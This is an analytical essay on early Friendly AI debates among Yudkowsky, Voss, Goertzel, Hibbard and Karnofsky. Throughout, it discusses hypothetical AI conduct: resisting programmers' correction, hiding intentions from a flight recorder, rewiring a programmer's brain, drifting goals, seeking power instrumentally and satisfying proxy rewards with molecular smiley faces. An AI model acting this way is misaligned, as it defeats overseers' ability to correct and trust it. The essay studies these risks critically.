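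Voss's engine also used feedback from its goal system to learn to drop actions that failed. Neither method helps if the top-level goal is wrong. An AI can learn from experience that flashing a monitor does not make a noise, but not that making a noise was the wrong goal.

### Letting the AI doubt its own goals

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its top goal as uncertain as well. It would regard its description of Friendliness as a possibly mistaken hypothesis about something outside itself. He called this external reference semantics.

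He illustrated it with a programmer who tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI takes this to mean that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the first version, that is its goal by definition, so it sees no reason to change when the programmer protests. In the second, the programmers have tried to patch the problem, but the AI concludes that its real goal must be to make the programmer satisfied with its goal system, and decides to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. In the third, it accepts the correction as probably closer to what a sane programmer would want, but it has already transformed the Midwest. In the fourth, it asks the programmer before acting, because it has misunderstood goals before and a few seconds' delay would do much less harm than losing the Midwest.

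The third version shows that an AI must expect that it may need correction, as well as accept it. It must expect this early enough to wait for the correction.

Uncertainty also removes the motive to resist that appeared in the example of the three goals. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that some future fits its description of Friendliness, and 90% sure that the description is right. It can then be only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% sure that the future is Friendly (ignoring the chance that the future is Friendly in a way the description missed). It would do better if it knew more about its goal, and it would lose its best source of that information if it cut itself off from the programmers.

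What the programmers type therefore counts as evidence, much as a test result does for a doctor. Yudkowsky imagined 100,000 possible worlds. The AI is 90% sure that an action X is Friendly, so X is Friendly in 90,000 of them and unFriendly in 10,000. In 9,000 of those 10,000, the programmer says that X is unFriendly. In only 9 of the other 90,000 does the programmer say so by mistake. If the AI hears that X is unFriendly, the probability that this is true is

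9,000 / (9,000 + 9) = 99.9%

One sentence from the programmer has raised the AI's probability estimate from 10% to near certainty, mostly because the programmer so rarely raises a false alarm. With 9,000 false alarms instead of 9, the same sentence would raise the estimate only to 50%.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up numbers like these, and that the reasoning was partly circular because a young AI would get its high opinion of the programmers from the programmers. The AI could at least test their statements against experience, so they had to be honest with it. If they called statements 99% certain and one in five turned out to be wrong, the AI would learn to read "99%" as 80%.

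It is much harder to see how to build this. A programmer could attach a number to each goal, let certain events raise or lower it, and call it a probability. Yudkowsky warned that this would create only "the temporary illusion of flexibility", because the AI would probably pursue whatever events moved the numbers. The design requires a concept of Friendliness that refers to something beyond the AI's current description of it. Yudkowsky explained in far more detail how an AI with such a concept should behave than how to give it one.

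### How much the AI would have to learn

Yudkowsky divided the work on Friendly AI into content (getting particular decisions right), acquisition (being able to learn Friendliness) and structure (wanting to learn it). He thought only structure was a problem unique to Friendly AI. Acquisition was probably harder, in his view, but nobody could build an AI intelligent enough to need Friendliness without first solving the general problem of learning.

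That leaves much to teaching. He thought that, with a good enough structure, programmers might in theory make an AI Friendly by answering its questions about real and imaginary decisions, without any formal theory of Friendliness. Even a teacher who relied on gut instinct might succeed. He stressed the "might", since an AI with no initial idea of what to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways. A young AI would take many things on trust, including some that it was "too young to understand", and check them later against its own experience. It would also follow human decisions that looked wrong to it, after complaining as much as possible.

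This is closer to Voss's plan of training a system step by step than the name "friendliness-first" suggests. Voss did not want programmers to type in the AI's knowledge, just as Yudkowsky did not want them to type in endless lists of prohibitions. They differed over what people must build before the teaching starts. Voss's 2002 essay barely described the goal system, while Yudkowsky thought builders had to give that system a desire to learn what its teachers meant, because more teaching might not help without it.

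### Precautions for a project under way

Yudkowsky wrote that every project should ideally have a flight recorder, a complete and tamper-proof record of everything that went into the AI, from which people could reconstruct any moment of its history. He wanted it running by the time a version of the AI first had access to its own source code. If the AI ever decided to hide its intentions, the record would include that decision, because the AI would have made it before the hiding began. To keep it hidden, the AI would have to defeat every analysis tool that people might later invent. However, a full check would take as much computing power as the AI had used over its entire existence.

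Projects with less money could have the AI help build a system that wrote readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI could not alter. They should also take frequent backups and keep the code under version control, which Yudkowsky called common sense for any complex programming project.

It is unclear how much of this applied to a2i2 in 2002. Yudkowsky doubted that a commercial data-mining program well below human level would need a full system for Friendliness. Voss's engine could adjust its own noise tolerance, a much more limited ability than rewriting its code or predicting what would happen if its goals changed. However, Voss regarded it as a seed AI, and one of Yudkowsky's conservative assumptions was that a self-modifying system could begin open-ended self-improvement before it had general intelligence. Yudkowsky's worry therefore applied much more to Voss's long-term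 plan than to the prototype.

### The Institute's plan to build its own AI

The Institute meant to build a seed AI too. Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute might dream of having enough money for a flight recorder, but was unlikely to have it from the first day. The AI was meant to become a "Transition Guide", which would develop nanotechnology and other powerful technologies safely and see humanity through the change. It might then become a kind of operating system for all the matter in human space, making it physically impossible to kill or harm anyone without their permission. Under this plan, a single project's AI would have the potential for nearly absolute power over the physical world, which helps explain why Yudkowsky wanted a large margin of safety.

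Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2007 book, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, is about how to build a general intelligence. *Creating Friendly AI* summarises the theory he was already using in 2001. In that theory, code implements the AI's senses, and the AI abstracts concepts from what it senses and builds thoughts out of those concepts. Voss also wanted concepts to come from the senses, so the two men agreed about more of the engineering than one might expect from their dispute over safety.

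The Institute still hoped to build its own system in May 2004. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that it would have to get the funding, find the people, solve the technical problems, carry out "the required teaching" and set a superintelligence in motion before anyone else threw something together.

Yudkowsky later thought he had been too eager. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that his 2001 self did not say "Stop" even after noticing the problem of Friendly AI. He may have been afraid of losing momentum towards the Singularity, but he thought he had mostly flinched from being unable to say he was ready to start coding.

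### Stricter demands from 2004 to 2010

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* updated the part of the theory about what a Friendly AI should aim for. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wish we were, and act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would follow his request without giving him what he wanted. Where people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI would call a programmer, suspend its work or shut itself down rather than guess. In *SIAI CV critique*, Hibbard credited the theory with no longer relying, as the Guidelines had, on undefined words such as "valid" and "good".

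Yudkowsky warned readers not to spend time arguing about this aim, because what a designer wanted would not matter without a technical solution. He now thought that keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrote itself was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was designing a framework for goals that did not automatically wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make humans smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

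He then listed easier projects that would kill everyone. One was to search AI designs for a few things that worked, without necessarily understanding why, and combine them into a system that improved itself. He named no company, but this comes close to Voss's stated willingness to use poorly understood algorithms. He also listed directed evolution, which Voss had rejected too.

According to Alex_Altair's wiki entry *Creating Friendly AI*, the argument that faster computers would make matters worse comes from the 2001 document. Programmers with enough computing power may be able to build an AI they don't understand well, but a Friendly AI depends on understanding. Better hardware therefore makes an AI of any kind easier to build relative to a safe one. Yudkowsky now wrote more bluntly that more computing power did not help with Friendly AI at all.

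By January 2010 Yudkowsky had almost nothing to offer an independent builder. In *Advice for AI makers*, a LessWrong thread, a contributor asked for advice for a friend who was about to start programming AI. The friend had a background in mathematical cryptography and was unlikely to listen if told not to do it. Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI was a "multi-genius-decade sized problem". He said the friend should first realise this, then find some fellow geniuses and spend a decade or two solving it. He added that general AI was also very hard, though less so, and he thought this was why the "would-be meddling dabblers" had not already killed everyone.

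Others tried to be more helpful. One suggested that the friend study statistics and machine learning if he wanted to make a useful tool, and leave self-improving AI alone. Another advised him to choose simple properties that his program ought to have and use theorem-proving software to prove that it had them. Tim Tyler objected to the idea of getting it right the first time, arguing that fifty years of attempts had failed and that Google was not the first search engine. Roko replied that a failed search engine doesn't stop anyone from building a better one, whereas the first powerful AI that failed to preserve human morals would leave no chance to try again.

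Some contributors also asked why Goertzel was the Institute's director of research when he was helping to build an AGI in China. Yudkowsky answered that he and Goertzel were each convinced the other was "mostly harmless". Somebody asked how much of this was because Goertzel seemed unlikely to succeed and how much was because Goertzel thought sensibly about the risk. Yudkowsky said it was entirely the first reason, which he called "perceived impotence".

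These were quick forum remarks, and the Institute's official statements were more encouraging. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the Institute's main approach as promoting the development of AI whose benevolent motives stay reliably stable as it improves itself. But at least one builder had heard the harsher message. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, published later in 2010, Goertzel accepted that advanced AGI might threaten human existence but thought the Institute's claims went far beyond that. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for the stronger claim, so he constructed one himself. Its first premise was that an advanced AGI without a "provably Friendly architecture" would probably have a hard takeoff.

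## Voss's case against putting Friendly AI first

Voss responded to the Institute's Guidelines with a commentary, *SIAI's Guidelines for building "Friendly" AI*. He once kept it on his website, optimal.org, but the text is no longer easy to find. Lifeboat Foundation lists it among his writings, without a date or summary. The Institute's side also put "Friendly" in quotation marks, for instance in KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory, so the marks in Voss's title are not necessarily dismissive. Readers can't tell from the title alone what he thought of the Guidelines.

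Without the commentary, the evidence for his reasons is uneven. His 2002 essay has no section on safety and mentions people who are afraid of AGI only in passing. A 2003 mailing-list message records that he disagreed with Yudkowsky but gives no reasons. There is more about his philosophy in an interview from 2005, two from 2014, and *Improved Intelligence Yields Improved Morality*, an article recommended in his Lifeboat biography. Of the arguments builders made against the Institute, the one most firmly linked to Voss is that better reasoning leads to better conduct. Whether he held the others has to be inferred from how he worked, what he cared about, and what colleagues with similar views wrote.

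### The message of May 2003

The message is part of an argument that Hibbard started on 9 May 2003 with his critique of the Guidelines. Hibbard thought the Institute was wrong to try to make AI safe by controlling how it reflected on its own thoughts. He wanted its makers to control its values instead, and otherwise only to make sure that it learned and reasoned accurately. He also thought the teachers of young AIs should be well-adjusted people, under public monitoring and screened in the same way as people who control major weapons.

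Durant Schoon, who sided with Yudkowsky, replied on 14 May that an AI should understand why people hold the values they do. If someone tampered with its values, or its own development distorted them, it could then work them out again from what it knew about humans and the world. He added that a seed AI would eventually become the most capable designer, and so the right one to choose the values of its successors. It had to be good at this from the start, he wrote, and if people could not ensure that, they should not try to build a mind.

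Schoon attributed this last view to Yudkowsky, said he agreed with it, and noted that Goertzel and Voss opposed it. He did not repeat their reasons, which had come up before.

Voss may have opposed this because he thought an AI could be safe without such a deep understanding of its values. Or he may have accepted that it needed one, but seen no reason to stop building until somebody knew how to provide it. In a footnote, Schoon suggested that the dispute might be the familiar one about "when" to work on Friendliness, not "if". He thought the answer depended on how cautious people wanted to be and how seriously they took the possibility that a danger would arise too quickly for anyone to correct.

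If Schoon was right, Voss was rejecting much less than the Institute's whole programme. People who agree that work on Friendliness is necessary can still differ over whether to start it seriously before writing any code, before the program can change its own code, or before it reaches human-level intelligence. Schoon wanted it very early, and expected Yudkowsky to explain his ideas in sufficient detail "before the first line of code is ever written". By then a2i2 already had a prototype, though it was meant to have only the abilities of an animal. Schoon offered his suggestion as a possibility, and he was on the other side of the argument, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from Voss would be.

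Goertzel saw a similar division. In a 23 May message that Hibbard quoted in his reply, Goertzel wrote that the key disagreement was between people who thought a hard takeoff was reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one.

Some people in the Institute's circle seem to have thought that the danger could begin very early. In the comments on *The Superlative Summary* (2007), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, one reader recalled that a contributor to the Institute's favoured mailing list had claimed in 2004 to have "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI. The reader put the probability of such an accident at "a fat zero". Another commenter, who took the risks of advanced AI seriously, agreed that the chance was close to zero, but thought published safety research could still make later corporate or military projects more likely to take the problem into account.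 On this view, early work on Friendliness can be worthwhile even if an early prototype is harmless, and it doesn't require anyone to stop building.

### Too little knowledge to design safety in advance

The simplest reason to build first is that nobody knew what a working AGI would be like. This reasoning fits Voss's willingness to experiment with poorly understood algorithms. He did not turn it into an argument about safety in his 2002 essay, but Goertzel did for his own system, Novamente.

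Goertzel took the Institute's ideas seriously, and the front pages of *Creating Friendly AI* carry his praise for it as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), a draft book section he posted in March 2002, discussed how to apply those ideas. Goals in Novamente were nodes in the network, and one of them was MaximizeFriendliness. Programmers could make it dominate by constantly feeding it activation and by encouraging links that tied other goals to it. The system would then treat those goals as subgoals of Friendliness, much as Yudkowsky wanted. Goertzel expected more difficulty after this step, because he doubted that the goal would keep its meaning once the system began to change itself.

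Suppose the AI modifies itself to stay Friendly, and makes a small mistake that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It will use this worse judgement to plan the next modification. Goertzel thought such a mistake was almost inevitable at some point, and that the errors might build up. The AI's concept of Friendliness might also drift without any outright mistake.

Goertzel did not think programmers could prevent this by adding another goal of never letting the concept change. Every concept in Novamente got its meaning from its relations to a huge number of other nodes and links. After a major modification, the Friendliness node could look exactly the same but mean something different, because the nodes and links around it had changed.

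Regular correction can keep an AI's idea of Friendliness from drifting far. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each round of self-modification shifts that idea by one unit. If all the shifts go in the same direction, a hundred rounds will move it a hundred units. If they are random steps back and forth along a line, many cancel out, and the typical distance is √100, or ten units. If people correct half of the accumulated error after every round, then even when all the shifts go in the same direction, the remaining error is 0.5 units after the first round, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third, and it never reaches one unit.

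Goertzel proposed something similar. He thought that continual contact with Friendly humans might be the only way to keep an evolving Novamente's idea of Friendliness close to theirs, since people who interact often tend to keep the same definitions of things. He wrote that finding out whether this would work would require a subtle understanding of Novamente's behavior, which his team was "very far from having".

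This is a good argument for doing at least some building first, because the missing knowledge is about how a particular system behaves. It also applies to a2i2's self-organising network. The AGI researcher Pei Wang made the point more generally in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute. He said that actual AI research would show which imagined kinds of AGI could become real. He also expected education to matter more than design in making an AI friendly, and compared demanding a "safe AI" to demanding that parents have only babies who will never become criminals.

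But the same ignorance is a reason for caution, because nobody can judge whether it is safe to let a system change itself if they don't know whether its goals will survive the changes. Builders can learn a lot from weak systems in the meantime, but they need to decide when to stop and check. Voss's 2002 plan never requires the company to solve a safety problem before continuing.

The Institute could also answer Goertzel's argument about drift. Goertzel understood Yudkowsky to expect that an AI capable of sophisticated self-modification would make too few reasoning errors for its idea of Friendliness to degenerate. That is not very reassuring, because an AI would begin to modify itself before it became that reliable, and its early errors would affect everything after them. Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis is a much better answer, because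 people could then keep halving the drift in the example above.

Goertzel's remedy depends partly on Yudkowsky's, because frequent contact with people will keep an AI's goals on course only if the AI lets them influence those goals. Builders may be able to learn most of what they need from experiments, but they have to work out how to get the AI to accept this influence before it is able to refuse it.

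### Karnofsky's objection to an untested theory

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Institute on related grounds. In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he wrote that its approach amounted to "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without first testing the theory experimentally. He thought a theory of Friendliness could at best reduce the probability of a bad outcome by a limited amount.

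Engineers usually discover that a theory is wrong when a prototype fails. The Institute's theory was about a machine whose first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it, so a full test would carry the very risk the theory was meant to remove. Theorists can check each other's proofs, but a proof may rest on a false assumption about the machine, and nobody would have a machine to check that assumption against. Voss's approach looks better on this point. If a2i2's engine learned to find rewards in a maze in a way its programmers disliked, they would see it happen and could change the code.

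But Karnofsky did not conclude that people should go ahead and build self-improving agents. He thought the Institute was ignoring the distinction between tools and agents. A route planner is a tool because it works out the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would set off by itself. Karnofsky believed tools were safer than agents, even agents with the best theory of Friendliness anyone could reasonably hope for. He thought the Institute was increasing the risk by encouraging a focus on agents.

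This criticism applies to Voss at least as much as to the Institute. Voss defined general intelligence as autonomous and goal-directed, and all three of his planned tests involved a system that chose where to look or what to do. Such a system is an agent from the start, and Voss planned to make it more capable.

Voss's experiments with a simulated creature showed what his engine could do at the time. He could cite them in his defense, but they could not show how a system would behave once it reasoned better than its makers. If he expected such a system to behave well because it reasoned well, he too was relying on an untested theory, and one much less detailed than Yudkowsky's.

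One participant in the same discussion conceded that even the most dedicated team might get Friendliness wrong, but insisted on trying as hard as possible anyway. That is a good reason not to build the same agent with less care, but it does not address Karnofsky's suggestion that people consider building tools instead. Developers might not stay with tools, however, because a company that can sell a tool can usually sell one that also carries out its own recommendations. Voss wanted to sell systems that would learn a job and do it.

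### Minds without evolved drives

An engineered mind need not have the resentments that evolution gave humans. Voss does not argue from this that AGI would be safe, though his essay is consistent with a builder concluding that an AGI would be harmless unless someone made it harmful.

The Institute agreed with Voss about the drives. Yudkowsky had told the Extropians the same thing in 2000, and *Creating Friendly AI* analyses how AI psychology is likely to differ from human psychology. KurzweilAI's introduction also discusses this difference, under the heading "From Humans to 'Minds in General'", after mentioning *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as Hollywood's idea of an unfriendly machine.

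Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion, though. Evolution gave people both sympathy and resentment, and an engineered mind would have neither unless its makers supplied them. In this respect an AI might be stranger than an alien, which would have evolved and would probably care about things like food and injury. An AI might, for example, run a dam with the single goal of generating as much electricity as possible. It would not hate the people in the valley below, but it would have no reason to keep the water away from their houses unless a flood reduced the output.

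There is one less reason to expect hostility from an AI without evolved drives, but the problem of indifference remains. Someone on Voss's side could reply that such an AI would have no ambition either, so it would do its job and leave everything else alone. That reasonably describes his prototype, which learned to repeat actions that had brought rewards, but it is less convincing for a system that makes long-term plans. More electricity, money and computing power are useful for nearly any goal, so an AI could seek them without any natural desire for power.

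### Better reasoning and better conduct

The best-documented part of Voss's case is his view that intelligence helps people, and probably machines, to behave morally. Danaylov titled his first 2014 interview with Voss "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!", and they discussed friendly AI as well as intelligence and morality. A month later Danaylov (2014), in *Peter Voss [Part 2]*, discussed with him whether, and how, higher intelligence can make us moral.

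Voss's philosophy gave him reasons to think so. A comment on *The Superlative Summary* preserves part of his 2005 interview with The Atlasphere, a website for admirers of Ayn Rand. He said he had come across Rand about twelve years earlier and had felt as if he were "coming home". He said her philosophy had helped him clarify his values and business ethics, and her theory of knowledge had inspired crucial aspects of his theory of intelligence. He mentioned in particular her explanation of concepts and context, which may be one source of his requirement that the engine's concepts shift with context.

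The argument from rational ethics to a safe machine assumes that reason can discover sound moral principles, that a more intelligent mind will discover them more reliably, and that it will then act on them. Philosophers disagree about the first assumption, which Voss's case needs. The second is plausible if the first is true. As Dung (2024) describes the idea in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a smarter person should, other things being equal, be better at reasoning and learning, including about morality. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg as perhaps the most striking exception.

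This historical evidence doesn't help much with machines. Many great scientists lived in countries at war with Germany, and others were Jewish, so they had strong reasons to oppose the Nazis that had nothing to do with their intelligence. They were also human, and if a person already cares about other people, better reasoning will help them care more effectively, for example by noticing that an excuse for cruelty is false. But it doesn't follow that reasoning would create that concern in a mind that had none.

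Most of the dispute is about the last assumption, that a mind which knows what is right will do it. A good con artist understands his victims' hopes very well and uses that understanding to rob them. Similarly, an AI might understand human morality better than any philosopher but treat it only as information about how humans behave, without caring about acting morally itself.

This is made worse because a young AI has to start with some goals before it is intelligent enough to understand what its makers meant by them. By the time it understands, it may already be working towards something else and have a reason to resist correction. Its makers would have to tell it to follow their intentions when it barely understood what an intention was.

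Voss's side can reply that real goals are seldom as precise as those in thought experiments. An AI with vague or conflicting goals has to interpret them and decide which matters most, using the same kind of reasoning people use when they revise their aims. A person who wants both to be rich and to be a good parent may discover that he wanted money mainly for his children's sake. So intelligence can change what a mind pursues as well as how it pursues it. That is probably true of many possible AIs, and it weakens the claim that intelligence and goals are completely separate. But this kind of reasoning only makes goals more consistent with each other, and a perfectly consistent set of goals may still include no concern for human beings.

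A further difficulty is that an AGI could follow Voss's own version of ethics and still be dangerous to humans. His essay on morality is subtitled *Rational Principles for Optimal Living*, and the Lifeboat Foundation explains that by optimal living he means maximising both the quantity and the quality of life. Such principles tell someone how to live well. For humans they may well recommend honesty and cooperation, because nobody is powerful enough to do without everyone else. An AGI would need different things to live well, if the phrase applies to it at all, and a very powerful one might gain little from cooperating with people.

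Voss also disagreed with Rand about volition. He told The Atlasphere that in her view volitional choices have no antecedent causes, which would mean that a deterministic machine could never have human-level rationality. He had spent several months developing and writing up an approach that would resolve the problem. Anyone who wants to build a rational machine needs such a solution. But if a machine's choices have causes, then the causes of its choice to act on a moral conclusion include the goals and dispositions that its builders and its experience gave it. On Voss's own account, good conduct in a machine would therefore depend on someone putting the right causes in place.

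### The cost of waiting

For Voss, delaying AGI would also have meant delaying its benefits. Danaylov titled the second interview "There is nothing more important and exciting than building AGI". According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Voss thought AI was among the technologies with the most promise for improving life. Wang made the argument explicitly for research in general when he told Muehlhauser that a ban based on "imaginary risks" would damage humanity no less than risky research would.

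It is possible to estimate how much this argument can support. In the early 2000s roughly 55 million people died each year, out of a world population of about 6.3 billion, or

55 million / 6,300 million ≈ 0.9%

If a safe AGI would have prevented all of these deaths as soon as it existed, which is a very generous assumption, then about 0.9% of the people alive would die because of a one-year delay. But if AGI might also kill everyone, the delay would save lives overall as long as it lowered that risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by nearly 9 points.

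These numbers can support either side, depending on how much theory would reduce the risk and whose lives count. Yudkowsky thought that the default outcome was very bad and that good theory could change it, so he would have considered even a ten-year delay worthwhile. Karnofsky expected theory to reduce the risk only by a limited amount, and if that amount were 3 points, ten years would be too long. The commenter on *The Superlative Summary* who defended research on AI risk gave a lot of weight to future generations, who would never exist if everyone died. If they are counted, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the same delay.

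His opponent in that discussion thought such reasoning invited fanaticism, because it rested on extremely dubious predictions about technology. He quoted Bertrand Russell's advice to act only on what is probably true, and to withhold action if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. He meant this as a warning to people who worried about the end of the world, but it applies at least as well to someone about to switch on a self-improving machine because they think it will probably be safe.

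The harm done by waiting also depends on how close AGI is. The defender of risk research wrote in 2007 that Goertzel and Voss often made extreme claims about what was practical in the near term and had been "visibly miscalibrated for years". By 2014 Voss had revised his optimism and discussed the new timeline with Danaylov. If AGI was still decades away in 2001, a few years spent on theory need not have delayed it, since the Institute could work on goals while a2i2 worked on pattern matching. A conflict would arise only when a builder had a system ready for the next step and the theorists were not ready.

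## Whether teaching can give a system its aims

Voss expected a2i2's system to get most of its abilities from experience and from teachers. In his 2005 lecture, he compared this to how children, and even animals, become smarter as they learn. Parents also hope their children will turn out to be good, so a natural question is whether people could raise a machine to have good aims.

### What "raising" an AGI could mean

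Parents teach a child facts and skills, reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and over the years the child forms lasting goals. These three processes are easy to confuse because they happen together, but one can happen without the others. A child may know what a lie is and be good at lying. If his parents punish him for lying, he may tell the truth at home and lie wherever nobody will check. He will be honest even when a lie is safe only if he has come to care about not deceiving people.

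Voss's 2002 essay is mostly about facts and skills. When a trainer names an object for the sight assistant, the engine links the sound to what it sees. Learning what a chair is called gives the engine no new reason to help someone who wants to sit down.

The essay also covers rewards, but someone has to decide what counts as a reward. In the maze test, the designers assign positive or negative values to groups of objects before the simulated creature meets them. They also build in the fact that positive objects are worth reaching, so the creature never has to discover it.

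Voss wrote much less about lasting goals. He named the designers, people outside and the system itself as possible sources of them, and listed "priorities and goal management" among the settings that the system must be able to adjust for itself. Experience could therefore change which goals the system put first, but he did not explain how it would decide which order of priorities was better, or how its makers would make sure its goals were good. At the end of the 2005 lecture, Voss mentioned a core group of advisers at the company who were trying to guide the technology as well as they could. Advisers can help a company decide what to build, but someone would still have to work out how to give the system good goals.

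Voss promised that the engine's capabilities would be "learned, not coded", but he does not conclude in the essay that its values would be learned too. Learning can improve a goal such as helping the operator, because the goal is partly made of concepts, and a system with a better concept of help will pursue a better version of it. But learning what help is does not give a system the goal of helping. As Hibbard (2003) argued in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, values can only be derived from other values, so a system needs some to start with.

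Ben Goertzel accepted this for his own system, Novamente, and proposed to instil its values through both explicit programming and "experiential teaching". If Voss had something similar in mind, the important question is what the programmers would put in before teaching began.

### Hibbard's plan to reinforce human happiness

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this in May 2003 and again in June 2006. Hibbard gave a much fuller account than Voss of how a machine might come to care about people. He was not speaking for Voss, though, and he wanted democratic governments to regulate AI, whereas Voss told his 2005 audience that legal mechanisms would be largely ineffective.

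Hibbard first published his plan in 2001. Engineers would build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. The more intelligent machines would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy, and would learn to predict what would make people happy in future. He described the emotion he wanted to create as unconditional love for all humans.

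On 11 May 2003, Hibbard explained how an AI's simple measures of happiness could grow into a moral outlook. He said that babies love their mothers because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As a baby learns, these values become connected to a rich model of the mother and everything around her. Hibbard expected the AI's measures to develop in the same way into an understanding of what makes people happy in the long term. He also expected its values to keep up with human values as those changed.

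Schoon asked why this development would happen at all, and why in the right way and for the right reasons. He worried that tiny machines might invade people and alter their brain chemistry to keep them blissful. Hibbard answered that drugs make people happy in the short term but not in the long term, and that an intelligent AI would learn the difference. This answer works only if the AI is already trying to produce long-term happiness. If its built-in measure responds to smiles, learning that drugged people lead empty lives gives it no reason to stop drugging them.

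The comparison with babies has a similar weakness. Besides a taste for milk and smiles, a baby has a human brain, and evolution shaped how that brain turns early attachments into love. An engineer who copied only the simple values would be relying on the rest of the brain without having built it.

Hibbard was most afraid of powerful organisations that would deliberately give their AIs selfish values, such as profit or military victory. In the same thread, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose. He was more afraid of someone "getting the definitions *wrong*" and building an AI that did something other than what they thought they had asked for. He also conceded that his own theory would be incomplete until he could specify how to teach the AI. So he thought nobody yet knew how to teach an AI safely, but he didn't reject teaching.

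### Smiling faces and camouflaged tanks

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI and global risk. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 plan and asked whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Such pictures might match what the machine had learned to recognise as a smile, and it could make far more of them than there would ever be happy people.

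He compared this to a well-known story about a neural network. The US Army wanted a program that could find camouflaged tanks, so researchers trained a network on photographs of woods with and without tanks. It learned to sort the photographs correctly, but it did so by recognising the weather, because the tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days. When the chapter appeared in a later collection, Yudkowsky (2012) added in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that he could find no first-hand report of the story and that it might be apocryphal, though failures of this type are a real problem for people who build neural networks.

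In the story, cloud is a proxy for tanks. It matches the presence of a tank in every training photo, so the network can get a perfect score by learning to detect cloud. Nobody notices the error until someone tests the network on a photo of a tank in sunshine.

Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, objected that he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than any person, and a picture of a smiley face would not fool it. In a later summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory, since the AI had to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human face.

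Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a person. He thought Hibbard was confusing the ability to notice that things differ with the ability to sort them the way people want. The AI in his example sees that a smiley is not a person but still counts it as a success, because it fits the measure the AI learned.

He illustrated this with two sets of data, which Hibbard quoted in his reply. In the first, which trainers use to teach the AI, 3 human smiles are labelled "plus" and 12 other things (dogs, cats, boats and a car) are labelled "minus". Later, the AI meets a second set of 18 things, including 2 human smiles and 3 smiley faces, along with galaxies and tiny factories that it has never seen before. Two of the rules it might have learned are

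Rule A: plus = a smiling human

Rule B: plus = anything shaped like a smile

Both rules get all 15 training examples right, but on the second set, rule A picks out 2 things and rule B picks out 5. Showing the AI a thousand more dogs would not help it choose between them, because both rules exclude dogs.

These are only two of the possible rules. There are

2¹⁸ = 262,144

ways to sort 18 things into plus and minus, and the 15 training labels do not logically rule out any of them. Whether the AI ends up with the sorting its trainers wanted depends on what kinds of rule it tends to learn. Yudkowsky's point was that this information has to come from somewhere, and more computing power does not supply it.

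Trainers can label only the cases they think of. They could show the AI smiley faces labelled "minus", and Hibbard pointed out that even simple networks can learn this distinction, but that deals only with smiley faces. In the same thread, Yudkowsky (2006) added that a young AI cannot cover the galaxy with molecular smileys, so nobody can frown at it for doing so. Once it can, the vast number of tiny smiles will outweigh any frowns.

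### Learning from human agreement

Hibbard had a better answer than appealing to the AI's intelligence. People agree very widely about what counts as a human being, and they rely on this agreement whenever they talk. An AI could learn to share it. In 2004 he had replaced his hard-wired measure with a two-layer design. One set of processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be reinforced whenever people agreed with its judgements. Another set would learn how to behave, and would be reinforced whenever people were happy by the first set's learned measure. The AI would keep relearning what happiness was, so an early mistake need not be permanent.

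Letting the AI learn what happiness is from human agreement is an improvement, because people could correct its idea of happiness instead of having to get it right the first time. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would arise with agreement. The AI would need a way to recognise it, and might learn to accept tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard replied that a sufficiently intelligent mind would match the human consensus if it were reinforced for agreeing with humans. But that assumes the AI already measures agreement as its makers intended. Checking that measure would require another measure, so at some point one has to be right without being checked.

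Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was using one bad algorithm to condemn a whole approach. He wrote that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem and that many methods can solve it, and he counted evolution and the scientific method as examples. Hibbard challenged Yudkowsky to show that every such method must fail, and Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard had not described one that would succeed. Yudkowsky was right about this, but he had not met Hibbard's challenge. He had shown that success in training does not guarantee the right aim, which is much weaker than showing that training always produces a wrong one.

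Yudkowsky had no working method either. He now described *Creating Friendly AI* as a legitimate example of what not to do, and could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he still considered correct. In a commentary printed with the 2012 chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen complained that the tank story "hardly enlightens" and that the chapter gave builders no practical advice. He asked where people who wanted to program Friendly AI should begin.

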